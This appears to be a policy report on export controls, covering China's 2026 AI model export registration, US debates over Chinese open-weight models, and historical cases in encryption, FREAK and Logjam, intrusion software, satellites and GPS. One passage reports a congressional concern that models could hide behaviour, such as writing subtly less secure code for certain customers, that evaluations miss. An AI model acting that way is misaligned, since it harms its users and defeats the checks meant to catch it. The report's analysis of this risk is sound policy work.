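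The list of controlled technologies was a draft, open to public comment until 15 November, and the announcement gives no date for a final version. The registration requirement took effect immediately and lasts until the final version takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. It must name the recipient, country, intended use and expected value. The requirement also covers exports already under way.

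Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, according to Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described this as state approval, and *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes a translation in which the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The account's Chinese post, *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, describes the companies only as completing the registration formalities and going through with open release and licensing abroad. That description better fits the announcement, which requires companies to register and mentions no approval step.

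MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some unreleased ones, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), which gives no such detail for DeepSeek. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions.

Beijing has not stopped the downloads, but *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, argues that Beijing has made clear it can stop them. That seems right, because once the rules are final, a developer will need a licence to publish the weights of a top model. Even if the ministry grants licences automatically, it can later stop doing so.

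### Downloaded weights and hosted services

The proposal controls the movement of technology out of China. When someone abroad uses a model running in China, only the answer leaves the country, so the ministry leaves API calls, apps, websites and online software outside the controls. It also leaves out small versions that run on a user's own device. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this approach lets Chinese developers keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight of technology transfers.

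Installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export, because the weights leave the country. How easily a company gets a licence depends on who runs the computers. If Alibaba put an unpublished model in its own data centre in Singapore, it could expect an automatic licence. If it installed the same model on a Brazilian bank's servers, it would probably have to apply for an ordinary licence. The bank could use the model either way, but it would hold a copy only if the model were on its own servers.

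The US Commerce Department took nearly the opposite approach in June, when it treated use of a running model as something it could license. China's rule is easier to enforce because officials need to watch only a few developers, rather than millions of users. It also suits developers financially, since hosted services bring in revenue while foreigners can run downloaded weights for free. A developer might therefore keep its best models behind an API even if no official asked it to.

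If foreign users moved from downloaded models to Chinese services, the developers could monitor them again, which is how Anthropic uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign. It is unclear whether a company like Moonshot would act on what it saw. It has strong reason to ban a gang of extortionists, but much less freedom to expose a Chinese intelligence service. Even if it caught someone attacking a British hospital, it might not know whom to tell. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September might carry such warnings if the two governments settle how it works.

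Monitoring also exposes honest users' sensitive data to the provider. If a hospital asks a hosted model to check its booking system for security flaws, the provider can see both the code and the unpatched flaws the model finds. Anthropic has argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data with the state. If the hospital runs a downloaded model instead, nobody outside the hospital sees any of this. Many defenders would therefore refuse to use a hosted Chinese model that they could have safely downloaded, and would keep using an older one.

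Attackers could also keep the older model, which limits how much monitoring can achieve. The misuse test gives a rough idea of the limit. On the simulated network, a downloaded Kimi K3 succeeded about 15% as often as the best American models, and it blocked nothing. Suppose a later Chinese model, available only as a service, would succeed 50% as often as the American models if nobody blocked it. An attacker does better with the service as long as it blocks less than 70% of attempts, because 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Above 70%, the attacker goes back to the stored copy and still succeeds about 15% as often as with the American models, well below the 50% that would follow if the developer published the new weights. The 50% is hypothetical, but the pattern holds whenever the new model is much better than the old one.

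Hosted access can also be revoked. A company that chose Kimi because no government could switch the model off would lose that protection if it moved to Moonshot's API. An order from Beijing could then cut the company off as quickly as Lutnick's letter cut off users of Fable 5.

### The July letters in the United States

In July the American press reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese models. Many start-ups had built products on these models, and on 22 July the Little Tech Association, a group of nearly 200 young companies, wrote to Trump and Lutnick. 环球网's *致信总统表达立场，坚持要用中国模型，美初创企业反对搞涉中国AI禁令* (2026) summarises the letter, drawing on Politico's report. The founders wanted targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. They argued that forbidding Americans to download the weights would not stop the models from spreading and would only make American start-ups less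 competitive.

Cost explains much of the start-ups' alarm. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports their warning that a ban would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic. The people making this forecast have businesses to protect, and some of them could presumably have switched to OpenAI's gpt-oss or another open model. The White House neither confirmed nor ruled out a ban in its published reply. A spokesperson said the administration was putting more into innovation to widen the American lead.

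Two days later a group of larger companies published a statement, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports 32 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir. They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed prohibition. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the advanced AI that attackers increasingly use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

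In the two letters, the start-ups wanted to keep using Chinese models, while the larger companies defended open weights in general as a source of American strength. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports the larger companies' warning that restrictions could drive more users to Chinese systems. Their position is compatible with both generous support for American open models and strict limits on Chinese ones.

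Several signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips these models run on, and Microsoft rents out the computers. OpenAI's reason for signing is less clear, since it earns its money from closed models, though it has published open ones too. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* notes that OpenAI signed while the White House was accusing China of stealing from Anthropic.

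Anthropic and Google are notably absent from the 13 signatories that Xinhua names, but the list is incomplete, so this does not prove that either company refused to sign. Anthropic would have had reasons to refuse, because it sells only closed models, accuses Chinese laboratories of copying them, and is the company that the start-ups expected to profit from a ban.

### The House report of November

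Congress took a similar position to the larger companies. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, made a longer case against Chinese models in a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The report compares the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars.

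The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), they found that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on computers in the United States, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

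The comparison with Huawei is weak in Airbnb's case. Carriers had to remove Huawei equipment from their networks and buy replacements. Airbnb would have to choose, adapt and test another model. That takes real work, but Lindy, the start-up that left Claude for DeepSeek in June, moved all its traffic within a month. Beijing also has no obvious way to switch off a copy of Qwen in an American data centre. The comparison fits better if Chinese developers move their best models to paid services. The committees think this has begun, and describe open release as a strategy to make other countries dependent.

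The committees' concern about hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss. They warn that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A model that wrote slightly less secure code for certain customers could do damage for a long time before anyone noticed, even if it ran on American computers. Researchers who have the weights can look for such a fault, but they may not find it. The committees put part of their evidence in a classified annex, so outsiders can't judge how much of this is more than a possibility.

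The remedies are narrower than the ban that start-ups feared in July. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open models. Such a rule would cover the uses where a hidden fault could do the most damage, but not Airbnb's customer service. It is close to the "targeted safeguards" the start-ups had asked for, although the two sides might disagree about what counts as sensitive. The report has no legal force, so Congress or a federal agency would have to turn its recommendations into rules.

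These American measures would do little to prevent misuse. Procurement rules will not deter criminals who hack into companies, and, as the start-ups pointed out, even a complete ban on downloads would leave copies on computers all over the world. The case for limiting Chinese models in the United States rests on protecting the organisations that use them.

### When both suppliers restrict

Third countries have mostly treated Chinese models as a fallback in case the United States restricts access to American ones. Chinese models now look like a less complete fallback, as the table shows for an organisation outside both countries.

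| What the organisation uses | Who can cut it off | Who can see its requests |
|---|---|---|
| American closed model | The developer or the US government | The American developer |
| Chinese model on the developer's service | The developer or the Chinese government | The Chinese developer |
| Chinese open weights through an American host | The host or the US government | The American host |
| Chinese open weights on its own computers | Nobody, for the copy it has; Beijing could stop later versions | Nobody outside |

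A start-up in Nairobi that uses the Chinese model Kimi through OpenRouter or Featherless depends on an American company for access. If the US government forbade American companies to host Chinese models, the start-up would have to use a Chinese service or find hardware to run Kimi itself. The House chairs' proposals don't go that far, but a general ban might.

Buying from both countries helps only if they are unlikely to restrict access at the same time. If each has a one-in-ten chance of cutting off foreigners in a given year, a country that buys from both would lose both about once in a hundred years if the two decisions are unrelated, and once in ten years if the governments always act together. The actual frequency is somewhere between these, and the events of 2026 suggest that the decisions are related. Mythos alarmed officials in both countries, and the next model with a dangerous new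 ability could do so again.

The United States also offers better terms to its trusted partners. China says its controls are aimed at no particular country, but the ministry promises easier exports for joint projects between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. A government could seek to join both groups, although either supplier might make it choose.

Weights that a country has already downloaded remain its best protection. Neither government can recall them, and they will keep working as they do today, but they will fall behind newer models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing and closed models kept improving at the same pace, a country relying on its last download would see July's lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks grow to 16 to 19 months within a year. The country could train the stored model further on new software and newly reported flaws, which would help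 with routine work, but it could hardly give the model the skill that separates Kimi K3 from the best American models. Its defenders would then face attackers with access to a newer model than their own.

For its advocates, denial works best in this situation. Their main difficulty has been that substitutes catch up, and without new Chinese weights the substitutes would probably improve much more slowly. Beijing could therefore do more than Washington to make an American restriction effective, by ending downloads of Chinese models. Hospitals and banks in third countries would also benefit, since fewer criminals would have strong models, but they would lose their own route to a better one. Whether they were better off overall would depend on whether at least one of the two suppliers still gave them access.

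## US export controls on encryption and hacking tools

Governments tried to restrict foreign access to software long before frontier models existed. For most of the 1990s, American companies had to weaken their encryption to sell it freely abroad. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption for some years, but they also left a weakness in web software worldwide that put both Americans and foreigners at risk as late as 2015.

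### Encryption as a munition

In the early Cold War nearly all encryption was military, so the US government put it on the Munitions List with weapons. Encryption was still on the list when banks began to encrypt transfers and shoppers began to send card numbers to websites. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which had no deadline for deciding, and courts could not review its decisions, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report by a 16-member expert panel of the National Research Council.

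In 1992 the software industry and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed on an exception to the export controls. Companies could easily export mass-market programs if the encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. The limit was 512 bits for the public keys that two computers use to exchange a secret key. The panel found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

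To comply with the export controls, Netscape published its leading web browser in two editions, an American one with strong encryption and an international one with weak encryption. The American edition was hard enough to get that most users, even in the United States, ended up with the international one.

Banks could buy strong encryption, and foreign firms under American control generally could too. This arrangement resembled today's trusted-partner access, and it left some legitimate users unprotected. A multinational company told the panel that intruders had broken into its customer-support offices in China and copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made that difficult because a Chinese company owned the site.

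The rules also affected products they were meant to spare. They exempted tools that only check a user's identity, but Kerberos, a widely used program for checking identities, could also encrypt messages. Most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all its encryption code to avoid breaking the law, which made it harder to use even for checking identities.

### Why a 40-bit key fails

A brute-force attack tries one key after another until the message becomes readable. A 40-bit key is a string of 40 zeros and ones, so there are 2<sup>40</sup> possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. On average the attacker succeeds halfway through, after about 550 billion attempts. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, calculated what this cost with equipment then on sale. A $400 card with a programmable chip could test 30 million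 keys a second:

550 billion ÷ 30 million per second ≈ 18,300 seconds ≈ 5 hours.

If the card ran continuously for three years, each key would cost about eight cents.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key has 2<sup>88</sup> (about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>) times as many possibilities to try as a 40-bit key. The first two columns of times in the table come from Blaze and colleagues. The last column is the 40-bit times multiplied by 2<sup>88</sup>.

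| Attacker's equipment, 1996 prices | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 of programmable chips | 12 minutes | 1.5 years | 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> years |
| $300,000 of custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> years |
| $10 million of custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> years |

A machine a billion times faster than the one in the last row would still need about 50 million years to find a 128-bit key.

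Amateurs soon showed that 40-bit keys could be broken in practice. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to decrypt a sample order sent to Netscape's online shop, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with a single $83,000 graphics computer, also in eight days.

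Blaze and colleagues point out that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes a computer little more work than encrypting with a 40-bit one. Weak encryption therefore saved companies almost nothing, and they sold it mainly because of the export rules.

### How the controls ended

Foreign customers had alternatives to weakened American products. By March 1996 the company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 American and foreign encryption products and judged the foreign ones about as good. Free software also crossed borders over the internet, as Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP did from 1991.

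The rules treated published source code inconsistently. In 1994 officials decided that anyone could export a textbook containing complete encryption programs. When the engineer Philip Karn asked about the same programs on a diskette, they ruled that the diskette was a defence article and needed an export licence.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court after the government told him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before publishing his encryption program online. In April 1996 a federal judge in California held that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution. An appeal panel sided with Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules first. The higher courts therefore never settled the question, much as Legion LegalTech's suit over Fable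 5 ended without a ruling.

The US government relaxed its encryption controls over several years. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's controls. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add, by the end of 1998, a way for the authorities to recover the keys. Commerce dropped that condition in 1999, but a well-funded attacker could already break 56-bit keys. In 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after a review, and exempted publicly available source code. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) partly credits the European Union, which abolished encryption controls between its members that year. The Clinton administration then relaxed controls on exports to those countries and several other Western ones.

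### What intelligence agencies gained

The controls failed to keep strong encryption exclusive to the United States because, as Woodward and Rogoyski write, knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software. But the government had a more modest aim. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council's panel that they expected to lose much of their ability to eavesdrop in the long run and wanted to delay that loss. Licensing also let the government learn in detail how new products worked and influence what companies sold.

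The panel concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. American companies accounted for over half of global sales of information technology, and few foreign companies offered encryption built into ordinary office software. A government study published in January 1996 found no general-purpose foreign programs with built-in encryption. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their word processor or browser, and a separate program helps only those who look for one, so these findings are consistent with the count of 1,181 products.

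The delay was therefore probably greatest among people who gave little thought to security. Some of them, including careless criminals and officials of poorer governments, would have interested an intelligence agency. Supporters of the controls noted that much of the traffic intercepted around the world was unencrypted. The major powers designed their own encryption, which export rules could not affect. The panel accepted that some targets already used encryption that nobody could break in practice.

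It is unclear how much the rules slowed the uptake of encryption abroad. Few Americans used encryption either, although they could buy the strong versions, so indifference must explain part of the delay. The public record also does not show which plots or military plans the agencies uncovered because a target had only weak encryption. The National Research Council panel still thought the policy had the wrong priority, and recommended that the United States promote the wide use of encryption to protect individuals, businesses and the government itself.

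### FREAK and Logjam

The controls caused their most widespread measured damage after they ended. Browsers and websites use a protocol called SSL, whose later versions are called TLS, to agree on how to encrypt a connection. To comply with the export rules, engineers built a weak "export-grade" option into SSL 3.0 in 1996 and TLS 1.0 in 1999. After the rules changed in 2000, many website operators left the option on so that very old browsers could still connect.

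In March 2015, researchers in France announced the FREAK attack, which forced modern browsers to use export-grade encryption. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a café's wireless connection, could alter a browser's opening message to request this weaker encryption. The website then sent a 512-bit key, which a bug in many browsers made them accept even though they had requested a strong one. The attacker could break that key and then read or change what passed between the browser and the website. Breaking a key cost about $100 by then, according to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016).

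Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, scanned the internet to count the servers that still accepted export-grade keys. On the day of the announcement, more than a third of servers with a certificate that browsers trust accepted them. Safari, Internet Explorer and some versions of Chrome had the bug. Users of Firefox and Chrome for Windows, which didn't have it, were generally safe even on a vulnerable website.

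Two months later another team announced Logjam, which worked in much the same way against a different method of exchanging keys. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself, so a browser could follow the standard correctly and still be vulnerable. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* why attacking many websites took little extra computation. The security of the key exchange depends on a large prime number, and 92% of the vulnerable popular websites used one of the same two primes. After a week of computation on each prime, the researchers could usually break a connection in little more than a minute.

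| Vulnerability and date of scan | Million most popular sites | Servers with a trusted certificate | All secure web servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, 3 March 2015 | 9.6% | 36.7% | 26.3% |
| FREAK, a week later | 8.5% | 6.5% | 11.8% |
| Logjam, March 2015 | 8.4% | 3.4% or 4.9% (the paper gives both) | not given |

The share of trusted servers vulnerable to FREAK fell very quickly, presumably because a few large hosting companies changed their settings. The most popular sites improved much less that week. A year after the announcement, 1.8% of trusted servers still accepted the weak keys.

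The US government had intended weak encryption for foreigners, but the FBI's and NSA's own websites were vulnerable to FREAK, according to Softpedia's *Strong SSL/TLS Ciphers Downgraded to Use Weak Crypto Key in FREAK Attack*. In Australia, the state of New South Wales was about to hold an election with online voting. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) found that a server used by the voting system accepted export-grade keys, so an attacker could have altered what the server sent to voters' browsers.

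In March 2016 a third attack, DROWN, exploited SSL 2.0, a 1995 protocol that also had an export-grade mode. Browsers had long stopped using it, but a third of secure web servers were vulnerable because they, or another server with the same key, still supported it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) still included export-grade encryption among the weaknesses to look for when scanning websites.

The scans counted vulnerable servers but did not measure how often criminals exploited them. The export rules were also only one cause of the problem. Programmers wrote the bug behind FREAK, and website operators had 15 years to switch off an option that nobody needed any more. Adrian argues that FREAK would never have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers designed SSL 3.0. The weak option did come from the rules, but better maintenance could have removed it long before 2015.

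### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement extended export controls to hacking tools. Its members, about 40 countries including the United States and most of Europe, agree on lists of sensitive goods and then control them under their own laws. Journalists and activists had found that companies in member countries were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The new control covered systems for creating, delivering and operating "intrusion software", which evades a device's defences to extract data or change how its programs run. It also covered the technology for developing such software.

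Security researchers largely accepted the aim, but many objected to the definition. To convince a software company that a flaw is serious, a researcher often sends it a working exploit and explains how it was built. Such an exploit changes how a program runs, so the explanation could count as controlled technology. In May 2015 BIS published a draft rule that would have required a licence to export these items to any country except Canada. An American who found a flaw in German software might have had to wait for a licence before explaining it to the German company. Under the deemed-export rule, explaining it to a foreign colleague in the next office could also have required a licence.

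*Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* describes how the fight over encryption had left behind an active network of security professionals, lawyers, academics and open-source advocates. Researchers and companies sent BIS more than 260 comments on its draft rule, which BIS never put into force.

The critics had little evidence of actual harm, and most of what they offered was predictions about the draft. The best-known concrete case came from Japan, which had already adopted the control. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrate new flaws so that manufacturers can fix them, because moving the exploits across borders was legally difficult. This shows that the rule discouraged a legitimate event, but not how many flaws went unfixed as a result.

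In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". This let researchers report flaws to foreign companies, and investigators in several countries exchange details of an attack, without a licence. The United States adopted the control with these exemptions in a rule that took effect in 2022. The exemptions depend on what people are doing, whatever their nationality, and spyware sales remain controlled. The June 2026 order initially had no such exemption, so foreign defenders lost access to Mythos 5 even for fixing their own software.

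Someone could pass an exploit to a criminal and falsely claim to be reporting a flaw. Governments accepted that risk because the alternative was delaying thousands of honest reports. The choice is harder with a frontier model because access lets the user search for any number of new flaws, while a flaw report usually concerns one.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Open-weight models are the closest parallel to strong encryption. Both can be copied for almost no money, and a government cannot recall a model like Kimi K3, just as it could not recall the encryption program PGP. Woodward and Rogoyski add that experts can move abroad and take their knowledge of how to build such systems with them.

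Weaker AI models abroad can also endanger Americans through shared software. If a programmer in Prague maintains code that American banks use and can check it only with an older model, the banks inherit any flaws that model misses. The risk from export-grade encryption was different. It was an option within the connection itself, so an attacker could force an American browser to use it, whereas a foreign hospital's weaker model doesn't let anyone downgrade an American hospital's model. The 1990s experience suggests that flaws missed because of a restriction could remain for many years after it ends.

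Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, so weakening it for export made foreign companies easier targets for American intelligence and for criminals. Withholding a frontier model, by contrast, takes a tool away from attackers as well as defenders. The case for restricting a model that can break into networks is therefore stronger than the case for restricting encryption was.

Controls on the best models are also easier to enforce than controls on encryption were. In 1996 a student with a textbook and an ordinary computer could produce encryption that no government could break. Training a frontier model takes scarce computing power, as does running the largest ones. A developer can also withdraw a closed model, which Netscape could not do with a browser it had sold.

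Limited computing power is less of an obstacle to matching older AI models than to matching the newest ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching today's best model would take about an eighth as much computing power in two years. A determined country can therefore build a model as good as one from a few years earlier, although the leaders will have built better ones by then.

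Sound 128-bit encryption from the 1990s still resists brute force, so a foreign user needed only one good copy to escape the US controls permanently. A copied AI model, by contrast, falls behind within months, and its owner then needs another. Each generation of closed models therefore gives a government a new chance to impose a delay, even if it can't keep any one ability secret for long.

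## US controls on satellites and satellite navigation

American controls on satellites should have been easier to enforce than those on encryption, because few countries could build a modern satellite, while anyone with a textbook could write strong encryption in the 1990s. The satellite controls made it harder for China to buy Western satellites, but they also gave European companies a reason to avoid American parts. In satellite navigation, Europe went further and built its own system, partly because it did not want to depend on one run by the US military.

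### Why Congress put satellites back on the Munitions List

During the 1990s Chinese rockets launched American communications satellites, each with a presidential waiver. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, describes how this trade ended. Two Chinese launches failed, one carrying a satellite for Hughes and the other a satellite built by Loral, both American companies. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would cover further launches, so engineers from both companies helped the Chinese launch firm investigate, without any US officials taking part. Rockets and ballistic missiles share much of their technology, and members of Congress feared that the engineers had inadvertently helped China's missile programme.

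In 1996 the US government moved commercial communications satellites from the Munitions List, which also covered encryption at the time, to the Commerce Department's looser rules. Congress faulted that change and reversed it. From 1999 the State Department again licensed satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules for exporting weapons.

The new restrictions covered much more than the conduct that prompted them. According to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), the companies broke the law by discussing a failed rocket without a licence, not by exporting satellites or preparing them for launch. But because of the earlier, looser rules, no government monitors were present to stop them.

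ITAR covered parts as well as whole satellites, however little the parts were worth. If a French company built a €100 million satellite with a €1,000 American connector, it needed US permission to sell the satellite. Under Commerce's ordinary rules, it usually wouldn't have needed permission, because controlled American parts made up less than 25% of the satellite's value.

### European satellites sold as free of American controls

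In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began to market "ITAR-free" satellites. China was the main market, because US rules effectively barred satellites with American parts from launching on Chinese rockets. An unnamed source in Time's *China's Takeoff in the Space Industry* said that European governments were encouraging companies that year to rely less on American suppliers, for security and commercial reasons.

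A Chinese rocket first launched an Alcatel satellite in April 2005, about six years after the American rule changed. The French-Italian company Thales Alenia Space later took over the business and had built four satellites for Chinese operators by summer 2007, according to the Space.com article *China Launches New Communications Satellite*. SpaceNews reports that a Hong Kong operator then ordered an ITAR-free satellite for €128.5 million to replace one that Loral had built. The French operator Eutelsat also launched an ITAR-free satellite on a Chinese rocket in October 2011, according to Connectivity Business News.

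These satellites did contain controlled American parts. For years, Thales had accused the State Department of adding ordinary components to the Munitions List to block sales to China. SpaceNews reported that in August 2013 Thales said instead that American suppliers had been wrongly labelling controlled parts as commercial since about 2000. One supplier, Aeroflex, had shipped 100 custom radiation-resistant chips for the satellite model that Thales sold as ITAR-free. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million fine, half of it suspended, to settle charges that included these shipments. Thales had already dropped the ITAR-free line.

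The best-known attempt to avoid the US controls lasted about a decade and never fully succeeded. There is similar reason to doubt Sakana's claim that Fugu Ultra carries no export-control risk.

### How much business American companies lost

A 2007 government study found that American companies' share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. Companies in that study estimated their lost foreign sales at an average of $588 million a year from 2003 to 2006. A later survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), estimated losses of $988 million to $2 billion from 2009 to 2012, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. Both estimates of lost sales came from the companies, which wanted looser rules and could not be sure which contracts they would otherwise have won.

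Hoffner doubts that ITAR caused much of the fall in market share. The American share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while ITAR still applied. The telecoms crash of the early 2000s also hurt American companies badly, bankrupting the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar.

The comparison is weaker still because the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order. Much of the revenue from 1996–1998 therefore came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied. Customers had ordered most of the satellites launched in 2002 by the end of 1999, when the new rule had barely begun to affect buyers.

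But these figures count whole satellites, so they don't show whether European builders stopped buying American parts. In the 2014 survey, 257 organisations said that US controls had led foreign customers to avoid American products or design their own products to work without them. One called itself "the supplier of last choice". Another refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite manufacturer because it could not tell whether the rules allowed the sale. Among organisations that used the export control system, 28% of universities and 9% of companies changed their research spending because of the controls.

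The damage to parts makers and researchers therefore seems real, while the 22-point fall in market share is poor evidence of its size.

### What the controls denied China

China lost almost all access to American satellites. Chinese rockets launched the last four in December 1998 and June 1999, under approvals that predated the new rule. By 2012, no president had granted a waiver for another.

The Departments of Defense and State also report that China tried to buy a complete, working constellation of European imaging satellites. US re-export rules blocked the sale. This is the clearest success of the controls, since the purchase would have immediately given China a militarily useful system. Washington could block the sale only because the satellites contained American technology, so each company that stopped using American parts would have reduced Washington's power to block later sales.

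The controls had less effect on Chinese rockets. De Selding, in *Globalizing small-satellite supply chain makes US ITAR regulations less relevant*, judges that they completely failed to slow China's rocket development, because the country had so many satellites of its own to launch. He judges that they did stunt its growth as an exporter of launches. China's 15 launches in 2010, one more than the United States made, were all for domestic programmes, which fits this judgement. The two US departments nevertheless treated China's progress as a reason to keep the ban, arguing that China would have bought and learned more without it. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how fast Chinese engineers would have advanced with American parts.

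Congress also required government monitors at launches of American satellites in most countries outside NATO. The monitors supervised more than 100 launches over about ten years, and officials know of no unauthorised transfer of technology in that time. None of those launches took place in China, so they provide little evidence of how well monitoring would have worked there.

The law based monitoring on the country of launch, so it sometimes left the greater risk unmonitored. An American manufacturer had to guard a table in Russia that had held a satellite, even after the satellite was on the rocket, but no one had to monitor discussions between American and Russian engineers about modifying a Russian rocket engine for a new American launcher.

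### The partial reversal of 2013 and 2014

By 2012 the Departments of Defense and State wanted to remove most commercial communications satellites from the Munitions List. The year before, the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licence applications for satellite parts going to 36 partner countries. Companies in those countries had to wait for the reviews, but the department approved 95.7% of the applications without extra conditions and denied or returned only 0.3%, or about six.

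The departments also argued that when foreign companies stop buying American parts, the US government learns less about what other countries are building. AI developers similarly learn less about what an attacker is doing when the attacker moves from a closed model to a downloaded one.

On 2 January 2013, President Obama signed a law repealing the 1999 rule, according to the Office of Space Commerce, and commercial communications satellites left ITAR on 10 November 2014. The reform made most sales to allies easier but kept the ban on China. A European satellite with even one specially designed American part needed a US licence to go there. Hoffner argues that keeping this ban made the reform politically possible. By contrast, the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 initially did not distinguish between allies and rivals.

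### Why the United States degraded GPS

Until 2000 the US military deliberately added errors to the civilian GPS signal, a practice called Selective Availability. A GPS receiver works out its distance from each satellite by measuring how long a precisely timed signal took to arrive, so a timing error of a third of a millionth of a second puts the distance wrong by about 100 metres. Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000) reported that civilian receivers would be accurate to 12 metres 95% of the time without the added errors, compared with 100 metres before.

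President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of GPS signals at midnight on 1 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) cited the benefits to transport, science and business, and the minimal effect on national security expected in threat assessments. The military had also shown that it could deny GPS signals in a particular region, so it no longer needed to degrade them for everyone.

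In September 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of GPS satellites without the degradation feature, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on its GPS website. That was a stronger assurance than Clinton's promise, because a later president could not simply turn the feature back on. The government could still deny the signal in one region during a conflict.

### Why Europe built Galileo

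The European Commission proposed a separate navigation system in February 1999, while the United States was still degrading GPS. Its *Galileo* (1999) describes how the Commission first tried to share control of GPS, but the Americans refused, mainly for military reasons. If Europe accepted GPS as the world standard, they would consider a statement of intent to keep the signal free, end the degradation and give notice before any planned withdrawal. The Commission wanted firm guarantees against disruption and a full role in running the system.

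The Commission also had industrial motives for building Galileo. It expected the world market for satellite navigation to reach €40 billion by 2005 and feared that American companies would dominate that market. It estimated that building Galileo would support 20,000 jobs. The Commission also worried that the United States might one day charge for GPS, and pointed out that the GPS signal was often poor in cities and the far north.

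In *The Politics of Galileo*, Lembke (2001) found that governments disagreed about which motives mattered most. France, Italy and Spain emphasised strategic independence, and a French official warned against remaining "under the yoke of an American monopoly". Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were more interested in competing for the market and wanted private companies to commit money early.

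Clinton's decision in May 2000 to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal gives a rough test of these motives. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) reports that some people speculated the decision was meant to undercut Galileo. If the degraded signal had been Europe's main complaint, support for Galileo should have weakened. But later that year the Commission still called a European constellation "a prerequisite for the EU's independence", according to CORDIS's *Galileo project set to continue*. Ministers postponed a firm commitment in December, which Lembke attributes to disputes over funding, security and the project's legal structure.

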